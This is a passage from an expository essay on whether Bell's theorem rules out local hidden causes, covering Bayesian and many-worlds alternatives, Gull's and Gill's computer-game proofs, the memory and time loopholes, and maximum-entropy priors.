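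Healey then removes λ from the factorization condition, arguing that quantum theory contains no hidden variables. This leaves P(A,B) = P(A) P(B) for fixed settings. The quantum predictions violate this condition, but so do the colours of Bertlmann's socks. Healey is therefore right that the violation does not show action at a distance. Bell had asked whether some λ could restore the factorization, and his theorem shows that none can if the settings are free. Healey accepts this and concludes that the outcomes are not independent effects of a common cause.

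### Changing the rules of inference

Jaynes complained that quantum theory mixes causes and inferences together. Some physicists have tried to separate them by replacing the classical rules for causation, inference, or both.

In 2013 Matthew Leifer and Robert Spekkens developed a quantum version of Bayesian inference. In ordinary probability theory, we get a conditional probability by dividing a joint probability by a single one. Leifer and Spekkens do the same with density matrices. Because the order of multiplication matters for matrices, they divide half on each side. If L is the left particle and R the right one, the conditional state is

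ρ(R|L) = ρ(L)^(−1/2) ρ(L,R) ρ(L)^(−1/2)

For a singlet pair, ρ(L) is half the identity matrix, so ρ(R|L) is twice the joint state. If Alice finds +1 along her setting, this formula gives Bob's particle a definite spin in the opposite direction. When his setting is at an angle θ to hers, his probability of finding +1 is sin²(θ/2), as quantum theory predicts. The change in the distant state has the same form as a Bayesian update, so it need not represent a physical change.

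Leifer and Spekkens wanted rules of inference that would work whatever the causal relation between two systems. Ordinary probability has this property, which is why Jaynes could reason from the second draw to the first as easily as from the first to the second. Their own rules only partly achieve this, because the matrices that relate one system at two times obey a different mathematical condition from those that relate two systems at one time. The rules therefore still depend on what causes what.

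David Schmid, John Selby and Spekkens took up the problem in *Unscrambling the omelette of causation and inference* (2020), whose title borrows Jaynes' metaphor. They divide a theory into an account of what influences what, an account of how to reason under uncertainty, and rules for how these interact. Bell's theorem applies to classical hidden-variable theories, in which influences are functions from causes to effects and reasoning follows ordinary logic and probability. Schmid and colleagues suggest that nonclassical versions of influence and reasoning might preserve the spirit of locality. They proposed this as a research programme and did not supply the new theory.

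### Records in place of hidden variables

In *Bell's go theorem*, Catani, van der Schaaf and Barbosa (2026) go further by constructing explicit models that keep locality and free choice but change what counts as real. Their idea is easiest to follow in the game version of the CHSH test, where each player receives question 0 or 1.

A local hidden variable acts as a plan that answers every possible question, and no plan wins for all four pairs of questions. Catani and colleagues object that such a plan contains answers to questions nobody asked. They replace it with two kinds of what they call records. A complete record contains both questions and both answers from one round, so it belongs to one pair of questions. A shared record belongs to two pairs that have one question in common, and it guarantees that this question gets the same answer in both. For example, a shared record might link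 the two pairs in which the left player receives question 0. It gives the same answer from the left player whichever question the right player receives, and contains no answer to the left player's question 1.

The four pairs of questions form a ring, and each pair shares one question with each of its two neighbours. A shared record gives neighbouring pairs the same answer to their common question, but no record links the answers across all four pairs. Matching answers for three pairs therefore no longer force a match for the fourth, where the players need different answers.

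The models also need a new rule for probabilities. The weights of the records for any one pair of questions add up to 1, as usual. If two pairs share records of total weight s, ordinary probability would give all their records together a weight of

1 + 1 − s

This exceeds 1 unless the two pairs share everything. Catani and colleagues therefore give up the ordinary addition rule across different pairs of questions. No experiment can test the rule there, because nobody can ask both pairs in the same round.

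A shared record must also be real without completely describing any round. Catani and colleagues represent it using a branch of mathematics in which a region can exist without containing any points. For example, the rational and irrational numbers have no point in common, but in this mathematics the regions they define on the number line still overlap.

They then restate local causality for records. Given the record, each answer must depend only on the player's own question, and a shared record must affect the answer to the shared question in the same way for both pairs. Their models meet these conditions and reach every CHSH value from 2 to 4. In the model for 2√2, each winning pair of answers has a weight of 0.427 and each losing pair 0.073, as in quantum theory.

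The models show precisely which part of classical realism one could give up, but they explain less than the word "record" suggests, because we can still read a record as an ordinary λ. A complete record then reveals both settings, and a shared one narrows four possible pairs of settings to two. If the four pairs are equally likely, the records in the version that Catani and colleagues illustrate for 2√2 carry about 1.57 bits of information about the settings. The minimum for any local model is 0.046 bits. On this reading, the models heavily violate setting independence and resemble Brans' model, in which λ is the pair of outcomes.

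Catani and colleagues reject this reading. They hold that the available records and their weights do not depend on what the players are asked, and that a round only settles which record occurs. But they add that nothing before the round determines which record that will be. The models therefore do not explain how two distant stations arrive at the same complete record. The shared records, which the account is supposed to rely on, can also have as little weight as we like without changing S.

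Catani and colleagues also have to assume some of what can be proved in Bell's framework. In a local hidden-variable model with free settings, Bob's choice of setting cannot change Alice's statistics. In the new models, they have to impose this as a separate condition on the weights. They have represented three quantum experiments in this way but do not yet have a rule for combining separate systems, which they would need to represent all of quantum theory.

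### Measurements with more than one outcome

Bell's theorem also assumes that each measurement has a single outcome. Bédard (2024), in *The Local Account of Bell Nonlocality*, drops this assumption and gives a local account based on the many-worlds interpretation. Each particle, instrument and observer has its own mathematical description, a set of matrices, and operations on distant systems do not change it. Together these descriptions are enough to calculate every joint probability.

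When Alice measures her particle, she splits into two versions, one for each outcome. Bob splits independently. Until they communicate, there is no fact about which Alice goes with which Bob. When they compare results, the record of the comparison splits into four versions. For a singlet pair with settings 45° apart, the two versions with opposite outcomes have a weight of 0.427 each, and the two with equal outcomes have a weight of 0.073 each.

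Bédard compares this to twins in relativity. While one twin is travelling, there is no fact about which is younger, because the answer depends on how they travel before they meet again. Similarly, someone with complete control over Bob's laboratory could in principle undo his measurement, turn the apparatus and measure again. This would change which Bobs each Alice can meet.

This account comes closer than the others to the physics Jaynes wanted, because its states are real and change by local, deterministic laws. But it does not fit his account of probability. If all four results occur, 0.427 cannot be a measure of ignorance about which one will occur, so supporters need another reason for Alice to bet according to the weights.

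### How people who agree on the proof still disagree

In *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof*, Gill, Helland and Jongejan (2026) all accept the same derivation of the CHSH limit and reject counterfactual definiteness, the assumption that a model can consistently include the results of measurements nobody made. They disagree about what should replace it.

Richard Gill accepts randomness that is physical, irreducible and nonlocal. In his picture, everything in the past of a given place and time is real for everyone, and the quantum state concerns only the future. Inge Helland treats quantum theory as a theory of what observers can know and derives its mathematics from the limits on the variables they can access. Bart Jongejan still hopes for hidden variables. His model has one at each station, and their joint distribution depends on both settings, so the model violates setting independence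 and local causality. He links the value 2√2 to the three dimensions of space.

Gill's position shows that someone can give up hidden causes without treating either probabilities or outcomes as personal. It is also the position furthest from Jaynes, who would have called physical randomness a mind projection fallacy. Bell's theorem cannot settle this disagreement, because all three positions are consistent with its mathematics and with the experimental results.

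### Whether the correlations still need an explanation

Jaynes wanted information alone to determine probabilities, ordinary rules to combine them, and local causes to fix a single outcome for each measurement. The Bayesian and local alternatives each give up part of this.

| View | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| QBism | Probability as a state of mind, with the ordinary rules | Objective priors, hidden causes, outcomes that are the same for everyone |
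| Healey | Probabilities that accessible information determines | Hidden causes |
| Leifer and Spekkens | Distant changes of state as inference | The ordinary form of Bayes' theorem |
| Schmid, Selby and Spekkens | The separation of cause from inference | Classical rules for cause, inference or both |
| Catani and colleagues | Real facts and single outcomes | Ordinary addition of probabilities, causes that settle the outcome beforehand |
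| Bédard | Real states with local, deterministic laws | Single outcomes, probability as ignorance |

The main criticism of giving up hidden causes is that it describes the correlations without explaining them. If Alice and Bob choose equal settings a million times, their outcomes are opposite every time. A QBist can say that Alice is right to be certain, but a critic will ask why her certainty is so reliable. Emily Adlam, a frequent critic of QBism, wants quantum theory to describe what happens in the world, so that observers and their expectations follow from the description. DeBrota and colleagues answer that her demand simply rejects the aim of QBism. They are right, but their answer doesn't explain why the correlations occur.

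QBists have a better answer. They regard the success of quantum theory as an objective fact and expect the theory's structure to reveal something about the world. DeBrota and colleagues admit that so far they have only hints of what.

Healey claims to explain the statistics already. The way the source prepares the pairs determines which entangled state is correct, and that state gives the probabilities we should expect. This does not explain why a particular photon passed. Physicists accept a similar limit for radioactivity, where a half-life explains how quickly a sample decays but not why one nucleus decayed today. The comparison is fair for a single station but weaker for two, because separate nuclei decay independently, while the dependence between distant outcomes is what needs explaining.

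Defenders can also question the demand for a common cause that makes the outcomes independent. Bell's theorem shows that no local explanation of this kind exists when the settings are free, so a critic who insists on one must accept either faster-than-light influences or settings that are not free. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks hidden causes require no such concession. But it does not explain the size of the correlations, since both the QBists' locality requirement and the models with records allow values up to 4. Bédard obtains 2√2, but only by assuming all of quantum theory from the start.

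## Can hidden causes that change with time escape Bell's limit?

Jaynes would not have accepted any of these alternatives while a local theory of hidden causes still seemed possible. He thought one was possible because Bell's integral appeared to leave out hidden variables that oscillate.

The idea is promising because synchronised clocks stay in step without any signal between them. Suppose a source gives both particles the same hidden direction, which then turns at the same steady rate for each. As in Bell's 1964 local model, each station compares its particle's direction at the moment of measurement with its own setting. The left station records +1 if the two are within 90° and −1 otherwise, and the right station uses the reverse rule. If both stations measure at the same moment, equal settings always give opposite outcomes.

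But this only replaces Bell's random λ with a clock reading, so the correlation is the same straight line as before and falls short of the quantum value at 45°. Other local rules can produce a cosine, but with a smaller amplitude than the quantum −cos θ. Gill notes that the largest possible for settings in a plane is −0.71 cos θ, so Jaynes needed an oscillation that could make up the difference.

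### Gull's two computers

Gull used to set the problem in a third-year physics exam at Cambridge. He never published a formal proof, according to Gill's *Comment on "Quantum correlations are weaved by the spinors of the Euclidean primitives"* (2021), but his lecture slides outline one.

Each station has a computer that may hold any programs and data, including clocks and identical lists of random numbers, but the two computers are not connected during the run. Each computer receives an angle and outputs +1 or −1. The task is to make the average product of the two outputs approach −cos θ for every difference θ between the angles.

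Suppose first that the left computer uses the same rule in every trial, and let A(u) be its output for the angle u. Equal angles must give opposite outputs, so the right computer's rule has to be −A(u). Now give the left computer a random angle u and the right one u − θ. The average product is

E(θ) = −(1/2π) ∫ A(u) A(u − θ) du

Fourier analysis lets us write A as a sum of waves, called harmonics:

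A(u) = Σ cₖ e^(iku)

Here k runs over all whole numbers, and the terms for k and −k together form a wave that repeats k times per turn. When we substitute this sum for both copies of A, the products of different harmonics average to zero, which leaves

E(θ) = −Σ |cₖ|² cos kθ

Every harmonic in the rule therefore appears in the correlation, with a weight that is a square and cannot be negative. The quantum correlation, −cos θ, contains only k = 1 and k = −1. All the other coefficients must be zero, and |c₁|² and |c₋₁|² must each be 1/2. The rule would then have to be

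A(u) = √2 cos(u − α)

for some fixed angle α. This function varies smoothly between −1.41 and 1.41, but the computer prints only +1 or −1, so its output has to jump from one to the other. No rule can do both.

For the rotating direction, A is a square wave. Its first harmonic has 81% of the total weight, its third 9% and its fifth 3%. The harmonics above the first turn the cosine into a straight line.

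### A different rule in every trial

When Gill wrote out the proof, he found a gap that matters for Jaynes. Gull had dropped the trial number from his notation, as if the computer used one rule throughout. A computer with a clock can use a different rule, Aₙ, in each trial n, as an oscillating cause would. The weights in the correlation are then averages over many rules. Gill's intuition was that such averages could not reproduce −cos θ, but he had no proof.

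He repaired the argument by adding a third computer to represent the source. In each trial it sends the same random number λ to both stations, and each station applies a fixed rule to λ and its own angle. The numbers are independent and always come from the same distribution. The weight of each harmonic is now the average of |cₖ|² over λ, which is zero only if cₖ is zero for almost every λ. The rule would therefore have to consist of a single harmonic for almost every λ, which is impossible. The third computer isn't needed, because both stations can run the same pseudo-random number generator from the same seed.

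This repair assumes there is no drift. In the 2021 talk *Steve Gull's challenge*, Gill listed as an open problem whether Gull's theorem still holds when trials need not be independent and memory is allowed.

The two computers cannot reproduce the quantum correlation even if their rule changes with time, provided their outputs do not depend on earlier settings. The coefficient c₁ is the average of A(u)e^(−iu) around the circle. Since |A(u)| is at most 1, |c₁| cannot exceed the average of |cos u|, which is 2/π. The first harmonic therefore has a weight of at most 8/π², or about 0.81, in any single trial. Averaging over trials cannot raise this limit, and the quantum correlation requires a weight of 1.

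Jaynes asked for a year to look for a hidden assumption in Gull's theorem. The absence of memory is one such assumption, but dropping it does not help local realism.

### Particles with memory

In Bell's formula, each pair of particles behaves independently of the pairs before it. Barrett, Collins and colleagues (2002), in *Quantum nonlocality, Bell inequalities and the memory loophole*, pointed out that a local theory does not require this independence. A particle could leave a trace in the apparatus that affects the next particle. If enough time passes between pairs, earlier settings and outcomes at the distant station could also affect the next particle without anything travelling faster than light.

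Memory can slightly bias the result of the usual analysis, which calculates a success rate separately for each of the four pairs of settings and then adds the rates. Without memory, the expected total for a local model is at most 3, while quantum theory allows 3.41. Suppose that after 100 trials three pairs of settings have come up 33 times each and the fourth only once, and that the particles have followed a plan that always succeeds for the first three pairs and fails for the fourth. The total is 3. The particles now switch to a plan that succeeds for the fourth pair and fails for one of the others. If the fourth pair comes up next, its success rate rises from 0 to 1/2. If the pair that now fails comes up, its rate falls only from 1 to 33/34. The expected total after the next trial is about 3.12.

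This advantage comes from dividing by unequal numbers of trials, and Barrett and colleagues proved that it disappears as the run gets longer. If experimenters just count successes, memory gives no advantage. The particles must follow some local plan in each trial, whatever happened in earlier ones, and no local plan succeeds with probability above 3/4 when the settings are random.

The trials do have to happen one after another. If all the particles at a station are measured together, the result for one can depend on the settings for the others. Barrett and colleagues found a local plan that succeeds in both of two simultaneous trials with probability 10/16, compared with at most 9/16 for successive trials. They expected this extra freedom to be unimportant in large samples but could not prove it.

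They also noticed that memory causes trouble for people who define probability as a long-run frequency. If memory can last indefinitely, repeating the whole experiment does not give an independent result, so it is unclear what the frequency would count. Someone who treats probability as a measure of plausibility, as Jaynes did, does not have this problem. His view therefore helps make the case against the local realist theories he hoped for.

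### Gill's five-computer game

Gill independently reached a similar result because he wanted to make a safe bet. The mathematician Luigi Accardi claimed that he could violate a Bell inequality with a network of ordinary computers. In *Accardi contra Bell (cum mundi)*, Gill estimated that 65,000 trials would reduce each side's risk of losing by bad luck to one in a million. One version of Accardi's program displayed correlations but not individual outcomes. When Gill ran it for a single trial, it gave a correlation of 1.4, although the correlation for one trial is the product of two outcomes, which can only be +1 or −1.

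Gill's *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position*, published in 2003, presents the improved argument as a game. An opponent of Bell controls three computers, a source and two stations. Gill controls two more, which supply the settings. Each trial has the same steps:

1. The source sends any information it likes to the two stations.
2. Gill's computers each toss a fair coin and send the result, 1 or 2, to the nearer station.
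3. Each station prints +1 or −1 before it can receive the other station's setting.
4. The computers record the settings and outcomes.
5. The opponent's three computers exchange any information they have, including all past settings. The opponent may also rewrite their programs.

The opponent aims to reach S = 2√2. Gill measures progress with a running score, Z. Equal outcomes add one point if the settings are 1 on the left and 2 on the right, and subtract one point for any other pair of settings. Unequal outcomes leave the score unchanged. After N trials, Z is close to N(S − 2)/8, so a local model should finish near zero or below, while quantum theory predicts about 0.104N.

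To find the expected score in one trial, freeze the stations just before their settings arrive and imagine copying each machine exactly. Give one copy of the left station setting 1 and the other setting 2, and call their outputs x₁ and x₂. Do the same on the right to get y₁ and y₂. All four values are now fixed, and the coins only determine which two of them the real stations print. Since each pair of settings has probability 1/4, the expected change in the score is a quarter of

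[x₁ = y₂] − [x₁ = y₁] − [x₂ = y₁] − [x₂ = y₂]

where each bracket is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if it does not. The four numbers are each +1 or −1, so the number of true equalities must be even. If x₁ equals y₂, at least one of the other equalities also holds and cancels the point. The expression is therefore 0 or −2, and the expected change is never positive.

This argument still holds if the hidden causes oscillate. Copying a station also copies its clock, which has a definite reading at that moment. The copy that receives 1 may wait longer before answering than the copy that receives 2. *Clearing Up “Clearing Up Mysteries”* adds that an oscillation too fast for anyone to measure would not get around Bell's limit either, because a computer could still simulate it slowly.

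A supermartingale is a running total whose expected change is never positive, whatever has happened so far. The standard example is a gambler's money at roulette. The gambler can study every previous spin and adjust the stakes in response, but the zeros on the wheel still make each bet unfavourable on average.

Such a total can rise by luck, and Gill used an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 to bound how far. Let D be the change in one trial. It lies between −1 and 1 and its expected value is at most zero. For any positive s, the expected value of e^(sD) is then at most (e^s + e^(−s))/2, which is less than e^(s²/2). Applying this to each trial in turn shows that the expected value of e^(sZ) is at most e^(Ns²/2). If Z reached k√N with probability p, that expected value would be at least p e^(sk√N). So p is at most e^(Ns²/2 − sk√N), and choosing s = k/√N gives

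P(Z ≥ k√N) ≤ exp(−k²/2)

The same bound applies to the highest score at any point in the run, so the opponent gains nothing by stopping at a lucky moment.

In Gill's example, N = 15,000 and quantum theory predicts a final score of about 1,550. Since √15,000 is about 122.5, the opponent needs k = 12.25 to reach even 1,500. The probability of reaching that score is at most exp(−75), which is less than 10⁻³².

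Gill chose this number of trials to match an experiment by Weihs and colleagues, who had reported a violation of 30 standard deviations by assuming that the trials were independent. *Requirements for a loophole-free photonic Bell test using imperfect setting generators* (2014) explains that memory doesn't change the limit on S but makes such counts of standard deviations invalid. Gill's bound is weaker than 30 standard deviations would suggest, but it doesn't assume independence.

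### The binomial bound

Later work made the bound sharper and simpler. *A Rigorous Analysis of the Clauser-Horne-Shimony-Holt Inequality Experiment* (2013) improved on the Hoeffding bound for trials that may depend on one another. Bas Hensen and colleagues then gave a version in 2015 that counts successes, as in the game with two players. Let W be the number of successes in N trials. For any local model, with or without memory,

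P(W ≥ x) ≤ P(Bin(N, 3/4) ≥ x)

where Bin(N, 3/4) is the number of heads in N independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4. The reason is that the chance of success in each trial is at most 3/4 whatever came before. The most that a local model can do to reach a high total is to keep that chance at 3/4 throughout, and it can do so without any memory.

In 10,000 trials, the probability that a local model succeeds at least 8,000 times is below 10⁻³⁰. Quantum theory predicts a success rate of about 85%, so the probability of fewer than 8,000 successes is below 10⁻⁴⁰. Physicists have since used this kind of bound to analyse loophole-free tests. It also gives a clear standard for computer simulations. In *Comment on "Dr. Bertlmann's Socks in a Quaternionic World of Ambidextral Reality"* (2020), Gill challenged believers in local realism to write a simulation that reliably succeeds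 more than 80% of the time. The physicist Joy Christian had published a simulation that seemed to reproduce the quantum correlation, but Gill examined the code and found that it computed the cosine directly from the two settings, without using the outcomes.

### Only the coins are random

The only probabilities in the proof of Gill's theorem are those of the coin tosses that choose the settings. The theorem does not require a probability distribution over the hidden causes, so the opponent's machines can be completely deterministic, as Jaynes would have preferred.

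We can therefore state the result by counting. With 15,000 trials there are 4¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of settings. Whatever programs and data the opponent chooses, fewer than one list in 10³² leads to a score of 1,500 or more. A frequentist gives the lists equal probabilities because the coins are fair in the long run, while Jaynes would do so because we know nothing that favours one list over another. The maximum-entropy rule gives the same probabilities. *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026) uses no underlying probability space and treats the experiment as a betting game between Scientists and Nature.

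Jaynes' distinction between inference and influence does not avoid the limit either. The proof does not drop a distant outcome from a conditional probability, which was the step he had objected to in Bell's formula. It assumes only that a station's output does not depend on a setting it has not received, and that the contents of the machines give no information about the next coin toss. Jaynes wanted the first assumption because he wanted a local theory, and he had explicitly granted the second.

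### Hess and Philipp on time

The physicist Karl Hess and the mathematician Walter Philipp made the most prominent attempt to escape Bell's limit with hidden causes that change with time. In *Einstein-separability, time related hidden parameters for correlated spins* (2001), they argued that the measuring instruments could have hidden parameters that depend on both the time and the local setting. Because clocks at the two stations agree, these parameters could be correlated without any influence between the stations. Hess and Philipp thought Bell's proof did not cover such parameters, and they offered a model that reproduced the singlet correlation.

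One of their targets was Mermin's simple version of Bell's argument. Two detectors each have three settings and flash red or green. When the settings are equal, the colours always match. Quantum theory predicts that with random settings they match half the time. To explain the perfect matches, each pair of particles must carry a list of three colours, one for each setting. A list such as red, red, green produces a match for five of the nine combinations of settings, and a single-colour list produces one for all nine. With random settings, the colours should therefore match at least 5/9 of the time.

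The list can change from one trial to the next, since every list gives at least 5/9. Mermin acknowledged in *Shedding (red and green) light on "time related hidden parameters"* that Hess and Philipp meant a different kind of time dependence, one in the instruments. In their 2003 reply, *Exclusion of Time in Mermin's Proof of Bell-Type Inequalities*, they repeated that he had not properly considered it. But at any moment, an instrument and an arriving particle together have some response to each of the three settings. Those responses form a list of three colours, so Mermin's argument still applies.

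Gill and three physicists, including Weihs, answered the claim about time in a 2002 paper, *No time loophole in Bell's theorem; the Hess–Philipp model is non-local*. They imagined performing one trial in each of a million laboratories across the galaxy, all at once. Bell's limit would apply to the combined results, although no laboratory would have had time to change. The proof compares what would happen under different settings at the same moment, and does not assume that conditions stay the same between trials.

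They also found the error in the model. Both stations share a hidden index, and the probability of each of its values depends on both settings. Hess and Philipp had shown that their other variables were local but had omitted this one. *A Loophole in Bell's Theorem?* likewise concluded that the model succeeds only because it is nonlocal.

Gill built a simplified version to show how a variable that seems independent of a distant setting can still encode it. Suppose angles are fractions of a full turn and the right station's setting is 0.125, or 45°. The left station has a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.7. A shared "time" variable takes the value 0.7 + 0.125 = 0.825, dropping any whole turns. On its own, this variable is uniformly random and gives no information about the setting. But the left station already has the 0.7, so it can subtract it and recover 0.125 exactly.

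Hess and Philipp, in *Comment on Papers by Gill and Gill, Weihs, Zeilinger and Zukowski*, replied that the proof refers to an experiment nobody can perform. They made the familiar point that no one can use all four combinations of settings on one pair, and added that measurements at different settings always happen at different clock times. They argued that the expression with four equalities and the supermartingale built on it were therefore meaningless. They also objected that Gill reduced time to a list of past settings and outcomes, a notion too primitive to describe a Foucault pendulum.

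The score does not require anyone to observe all four values in one trial, which would be impossible. Each trial adds +1, 0 or −1 according to the two outcomes the stations print. The four values enter only when we calculate the expected score, and any local theory has to supply them, because it must specify how a station would respond to either setting. Different settings occur at different times, but the coins decide which setting occurs when, so no combination of settings can systematically coincide with favourable clock readings. A pendulum at one of the stations would also be part of the machine we copy. Its motion between trials can be continuous and arbitrarily complicated, because the proof uses only its state when the setting arrives.

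### Geurdes' objections

Han Geurdes raised a different objection to the statistical argument. *CHSH is not supported with supermartingale statistics* (Geurdes, 2013) claims that a supermartingale requires the probability of losing a point to decline as the trials continue, which would be physically unrealistic. To reach this conclusion, he compared the probability of a sequence of results with that of a longer sequence that also ends in a loss. But longer sequences are less probable even when the chance of a loss on each trial stays the same, just as ten heads in a row is less probable than nine with the same coin.

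Geurdes also assumed that the score rarely stays the same, but in Gill's game it stays the same in most trials. Quantum theory predicts that the outcomes are equal, and so change the score, in only about 32% of trials.

Geurdes (2014), in *A probability loophole in the CHSH*, made a different claim, that local hidden variables have a nonzero probability of producing S above 2. Gill (2015), in *No probability loophole in the CHSH*, replied that averaging over any probability distribution for λ gives an S between −2 and 2. If Geurdes' procedure generates local models at random, every one must obey this limit. Gill suggested that Geurdes program the procedure and run it until it produced an exception. Geurdes (2015), in *Why one can maintain that there is a probability loophole in the CHSH*, maintained that the probability is still nonzero.

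He is right in the sense that a finite set of data can exceed the limit of 2 by luck, since the limit applies to a model's true averages. Gill himself had said so in 2003, noting that stations printing the results of fair coin tosses could even reach S = 4. But in a run of 15,000 trials, the chance of imitating the quantum result by luck is below 10⁻³².

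## Can a maximum-entropy prior rescue a local model?

A local model needs a prior for λ and rules that turn λ and a setting into an outcome. Clocks, memory and clever programs change only the rules. Changing the prior cannot raise the CHSH value above the local limit, because that limit holds for each value of λ. A follower of Jaynes might hope otherwise, since Jaynes' method is mainly for choosing priors and Bell left the nature of λ open.

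### The limit holds for each λ

Fix λ, and let A, A′, B and B′ stand for the average outcomes that the model gives for the four settings. They lie between −1 and 1, so

S(λ) = A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′)

lies between −2 and 2, as in the original derivation. The CHSH value of the whole model is the average

S = ∫ S(λ) p(λ) dλ

An average of numbers between −2 and 2 also lies between −2 and 2. This argument requires only that p(λ) is never negative and integrates to 1, which is true of every prior, whether it comes from the maximum-entropy rule, a symmetry or a guess. Averaging over several priors, or revising the prior after each trial, does not change the limit.

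The same p(λ) must apply to all four pairs of settings, since a prior that depends on the settings violates setting independence. *On the polemic assessment of what Bell did* (2025) points out that the definition of local causality doesn't involve the distribution of λ. The distribution is used only to derive the inequality, as the weights of an average.

Jaynes could explain his failed prediction for Wolf's die by finding another fact about the die. Another fact about the hidden variable λ could similarly change its distribution p(λ), but no choice of p(λ) makes a local model predict the correct correlations.

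### Uniform priors on directions

If we know only that λ is a direction in space, Jaynes' rule makes all directions equally probable. Bell's 1964 model already assumes this, so its correlation remains −1 + 2θ/π and |S| remains 2 for the standard CHSH angles. Levy's graduate textbook *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) works through this case.

A less even prior makes no difference at these angles. The table gives the product of the two outcomes for each possible direction of λ, projected onto the plane of the settings. Reversing λ flips every outcome, so the products stay the same.

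| Direction of λ | Settings 0° and 45° | Settings 0° and 135° | Settings 90° and 45° | Settings 90° and 135° | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 45° | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| 45° to 90° | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 90° to 135° | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 135° to 180° | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Uniform prior | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Quantum theory | −0.707 | +0.707 | −0.707 | −0.707 | −2.83 |

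Every direction gives S = −2, so averaging over any prior also gives S = −2. A prior can only move errors from one pair of settings to another. Each of the first four rows has one product with the wrong sign, in a different column for each row. To match quantum theory, each wrong sign would have to occur in 14.6% of trials. The four groups of directions would then have a total probability of 0.586, but their probabilities must add up to 1.

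Potvin's model with partly random outcomes behaves in the same way. If the left particle's spin points at an angle φ in the plane of the settings, its average outcomes at 0° and 90° are cos φ and sin φ. Putting these and the right-hand averages into the formula gives

S(φ) = −√2 (cos²φ + sin²φ) = −√2

for every φ. A prior other than the uniform one would change the correlation from −½ cos θ, but the size of S at these settings would still be √2.

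### The largest cosine a local model can reach

Other rules for the outcomes do better than Potvin's while keeping the shape of the quantum curve. If the correlation is −v cos θ, the standard angles give |S| = 2√2 v, so v can be at most 1/√2 (about 0.707) in a local model. Acín, Gisin and Toner, in *Grothendieck's constant and local models for noisy entangled quantum states*, show that a local model can reach this value when the settings lie in a plane. Quantum theory predicts the same weakened cosine when a fraction v of the pairs are in the singlet state and the rest are random noise. Local realism can therefore explain a planar experiment in which at least 29.3% of the pairs are noise.

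If the settings can point anywhere in space, the largest v is lower, and nobody knows its exact value. Designolle, Iommazzo and colleagues (2023), in *Improved local models and new Bell inequalities via Frank-Wolfe algorithms*, proved that it lies between 0.6875 and 0.6961. For the lower figure, they chose 406 directions spread over a sphere and used a computer to search for a mixture of lists of predetermined outcomes. The final mixture contained 78,747 of the 2⁸¹¹ distinct lists. They then extended the model to the directions in between. The upper figure comes from a Bell inequality with 97 settings at each station.

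In effect, the computer was searching for the best prior over hidden causes. After about a month, the result was still more than 30% below the singlet correlation. *Better bounds on finite-order Grothendieck constants* (Designolle, Vértesi and Pokutta, 2024) describes related limits for more complex quantum systems. Only the planar value in the whole family of limits is known exactly.

### Constraints that no distribution satisfies

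Any local model of the CHSH experiment is equivalent, by Fine's theorem, to a probability distribution over the 16 possible lists of values for A, A′, B and B′. We can therefore apply Jaynes' rule directly to these lists, with the correlations as constraints, even if a direction is too simple to describe the hidden causes.

Suppose the four correlations have the same signs as in quantum theory and a common size c. For each list, define

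g = −AB + AB′ − A′B − A′B′

Eight lists give g = 2 and the other eight give g = −2. The constraints require g to average 4c. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the distribution with the largest entropy makes each list's probability proportional to e^(βg), where β satisfies

tanh 2β = 2c

The function tanh x is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which always lies between −1 and 1. When c is zero, β is also zero, all 16 lists are equally probable, and the entropy is 4 bits. When c is 0.4, the eight lists with g = 2 have a total probability of 0.9 and the entropy is about 3.47 bits. As c approaches 0.5, β grows without limit and the entropy falls to 3 bits. In the limit, only the eight lists with g = 2 remain, each with probability 1/8. These are the four rows of the table above and their opposites, so at these settings the uniform prior on directions gives the maximum-entropy distribution for c = 0.5.

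Quantum theory has c = 0.707, which would require tanh 2β = 1.41. No β satisfies this equation, because tanh never exceeds 1, and a computer program trying to solve it would keep increasing β forever. The maximum-entropy rule can choose only among distributions that fit the constraints, and here there are none. Jizba and Korbel (2018) state explicitly in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* that the constraints must pick out a set of distributions that includes the true one.

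In Jaynes' terms, the information contradicts the hypothesis space, the set of possibilities to which we assign probabilities. The 16 lists cover everything that local hidden causes could do in this experiment. If the correlations are right and the settings are free, a reasoner who follows Jaynes has to replace the hypothesis space, for example with one that lets an outcome depend on the distant setting.

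If the only constraint is a single correlation E, the maximum-entropy rule gives each pair of outcomes A and B the probability (1 + AB E)/4, the same as in quantum theory.

One can still solve the equations by allowing negative probabilities. *Contrasting Implications of the Frequentist and Bayesian Interpretations of Probability* (2018) describes the failure of the joint distribution in this way. In our example, each favourable list would have probability 0.151 and each unfavourable one −0.026. *Probabilistic Inequalities and Upper Probabilities in Quantum Mechanical Entanglement* (2010) proposes the milder change of using upper probabilities, which satisfy inequalities instead of the usual equations and may add up to more than 1 over separate cases. Both proposals give up rules that Jaynes regarded as the laws of consistent reasoning, so neither can help defend his version of local realism.

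Maximum entropy does produce a local model if we ignore enough of the data. In *Relational Hidden Variables And Non-Locality*, Abramsky (2010) considers only which outcomes are possible, not how often they occur. He proves that if local hidden causes can explain those possibilities, then some local model with probabilities has the same possibilities, and he characterises his construction of it by a maximum-entropy property. At the standard CHSH angles, every pair of outcomes is possible. Someone who knew only that would assign all four pairs equal probability, which gives S = 0. In the Hardy argument, the forbidden results and the one result that must be possible rule out a local model even without frequencies.

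### The same conflict in bits

Cerf and Adami (1996), in *Entropic Bell Inequalities*, express the conflict in units of information. Let I(A:C) be the mutual information between two outcomes. If each outcome is +1 half the time and the two are equal with probability p, then

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Now suppose that A, B and C have a joint distribution. Since C contains only one bit, A and B can separately reveal more than one bit about it in total only if they partly repeat each other. Any repetition means that A and B also carry information about each other. Therefore

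I(A:C) + I(B:C) − I(A:B) ≤ 1

In this experiment, A and B are the left outcomes at 0° and about 45.5°, and C is the right outcome at about 22.7°. Nobody can measure A and B on the same particle, but the right outcome at 0° is always the opposite of A, so it can stand in for A. Quantum theory gives 0.76 bits for each of the first two terms and 0.39 bits for the third. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 1.13 bits, which exceeds the limit of 1.

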